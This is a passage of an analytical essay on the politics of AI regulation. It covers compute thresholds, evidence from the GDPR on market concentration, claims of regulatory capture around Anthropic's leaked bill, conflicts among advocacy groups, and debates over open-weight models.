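
Sacks said that a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations was about 100 times below what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The EU's AI Act uses the same cutoff. His comparison is uncertain because developers rarely publish these figures, but the cost of reaching the cutoff can be estimated. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip since 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at $2 an hour, which many well-funded startups can afford.

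Most of the custom models that Sacks worries about cost far less, because companies make them by fine-tuning existing models. A law that counts only the new training would exempt nearly all of them, but one that also counts the computing used to train the original model could cover a small firm that spent a few thousand dollars. SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning was one solution.

Safety advocates have a reason not to set the threshold too high, since any exemption that spares a startup the fixed costs also covers whatever it builds. VandeHei and Allen note that these advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

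### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The GDPR is the best available test of whether a digital rule helps large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites dropped small technology vendors more often than large ones, which raised market concentration by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, about seven months after enforcement began, and lasted only among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

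Other researchers found longer-lasting effects. Christian Peukert and colleagues, in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. Vendors in general lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. This is evidence of less entry, which may lead to more concentration but isn't the same thing.

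The GDPR, which Google didn't ask for, gives Andreessen and Sacks evidence that a rule can favor the largest companies even when those companies didn't want it. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the GDPR covers nearly every organization that handles personal data, with few exemptions for small ones, while SB 53 covers only a handful of developers.

Part of the comparison still holds. Websites dropped small vendors partly because the sites could be held responsible for what a vendor did, and big vendors looked safer. Business customers might choose AI models the same way. A hospital may prefer a model that has passed an official audit, so a startup that falls below the threshold for audits could still lose customers because it has no audit to show them.

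### Capture by weak rules

Critics who want strict regulation charge instead that companies capture a law by making it too weak. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. He suspected that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety, and feared that passing the bill would prevent stronger laws later.

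This text is better evidence than anything Sacks has produced, because a company wrote it for legislators. It also contradicts him. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too heavy for its competitors, while Hashim thinks it wrote rules that are too light for itself. Both could be right about different proposals, but Sacks would drop the rules and Hashim would strengthen them.

*The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, offers an explanation for both. Lawmakers know little about AI, so they ask the companies they mean to regulate, and those companies end up writing the rules. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to suppose that Amodei's worry was genuine, but objected that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares.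 Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for thinking no regulation was needed, but also opposed leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Andreessen's argument might have pulled people like Karpf and Noah away from the pro-regulation coalition, because they distrust the large labs. They accepted much of the suspicion but still wanted rules. For them at least, the capture argument changed their view of who should write the law without reducing their support for having one.

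### Gains for advocates, politicians and foreign developers

Advocacy groups can gain from fighting each other because they depend on attention and donations, and attacks get attention. Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden, in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), analyzed 2.7 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. With each additional word about the opposing party, the odds that people would share a post rose by 67%. The AI camps aren't political parties, and there appears to be no similar study of them, but the incentive is probably much the same.

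The super PACs are the clearest case. Leading the Future and Public First can each cite the other's balance when asking donors for more, which benefits the people who run them even when the two groups' spending cancels out.

For safety groups, attacking Anthropic is a riskier way to raise money, because the company's staff and founders may soon be the field's largest donors. The attacks did get results in October. Safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the leaked bill, and within four days of its publication Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In a November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly be a floor that states can exceed, and the advocates may deserve some credit for that. But the company had told Congress in June not to override state laws without a rigorous federal one (Sunil,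 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*), so the essay was partly a return to the company's earlier position.

A quarrel among people who want regulation therefore doesn't always help those who oppose it. It can produce a better bill if the criticism comes before the vote and the critics would accept an improved text, though not all of them would. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate an international deal.

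Politicians gained from several of the splits. Newsom vetoed a strict bill, signed a milder one a year later and kept working relations with both sides. Blackburn got credit for ending the moratorium and then a role in negotiating its replacement. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that by October 2026 lawmakers and White House officials saw AI executives as a political liability, which made opposing them useful in itself.

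Foreign developers gained without having to lobby much. In July 2026, Sacks pointed out that the startup Thinking Machines, like Cursor, had built on a Moonshot model. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported his claim that treating such models as tainted would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open source. He was defending American companies, but the same argument benefits Moonshot.

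Open models also limit what closed labs can charge, even if few customers switch, because customers can always threaten to (Patience, *Patience on AI*, 2026). Restricting open weights is therefore the rule most likely to raise the leading labs' profits. OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open models in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Within two weeks OpenAI had signed the industry letter against restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to shape the rules in its own favor.

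### Frames that backfired

The companies behind the moratorium lost the vote, and their campaign united child-safety groups, governors and unions against them. States went on passing AI laws afterward. Leading the Future also provoked opposition, with more than 170 Democratic organizers and campaign staff urging party leaders to refuse its money, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A donation meant to buy influence could therefore lose a candidate support.

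The China framing backfired on Andreessen Horowitz in the fight over Chinese open models, and it caused Sacks similar trouble with the administration's allies in the technology industry. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) described those allies as split over whether national security justified limits on access to America's most advanced models. Sacks thought such limits would undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, but saying that AI will decide a contest between great powers gives the government a reason to control it.

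Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the leak put Anthropic, long seen as the safety-promoting lab, on the defensive. Its reputation for caution hurt it, because a weak draft from Meta would have been less surprising.
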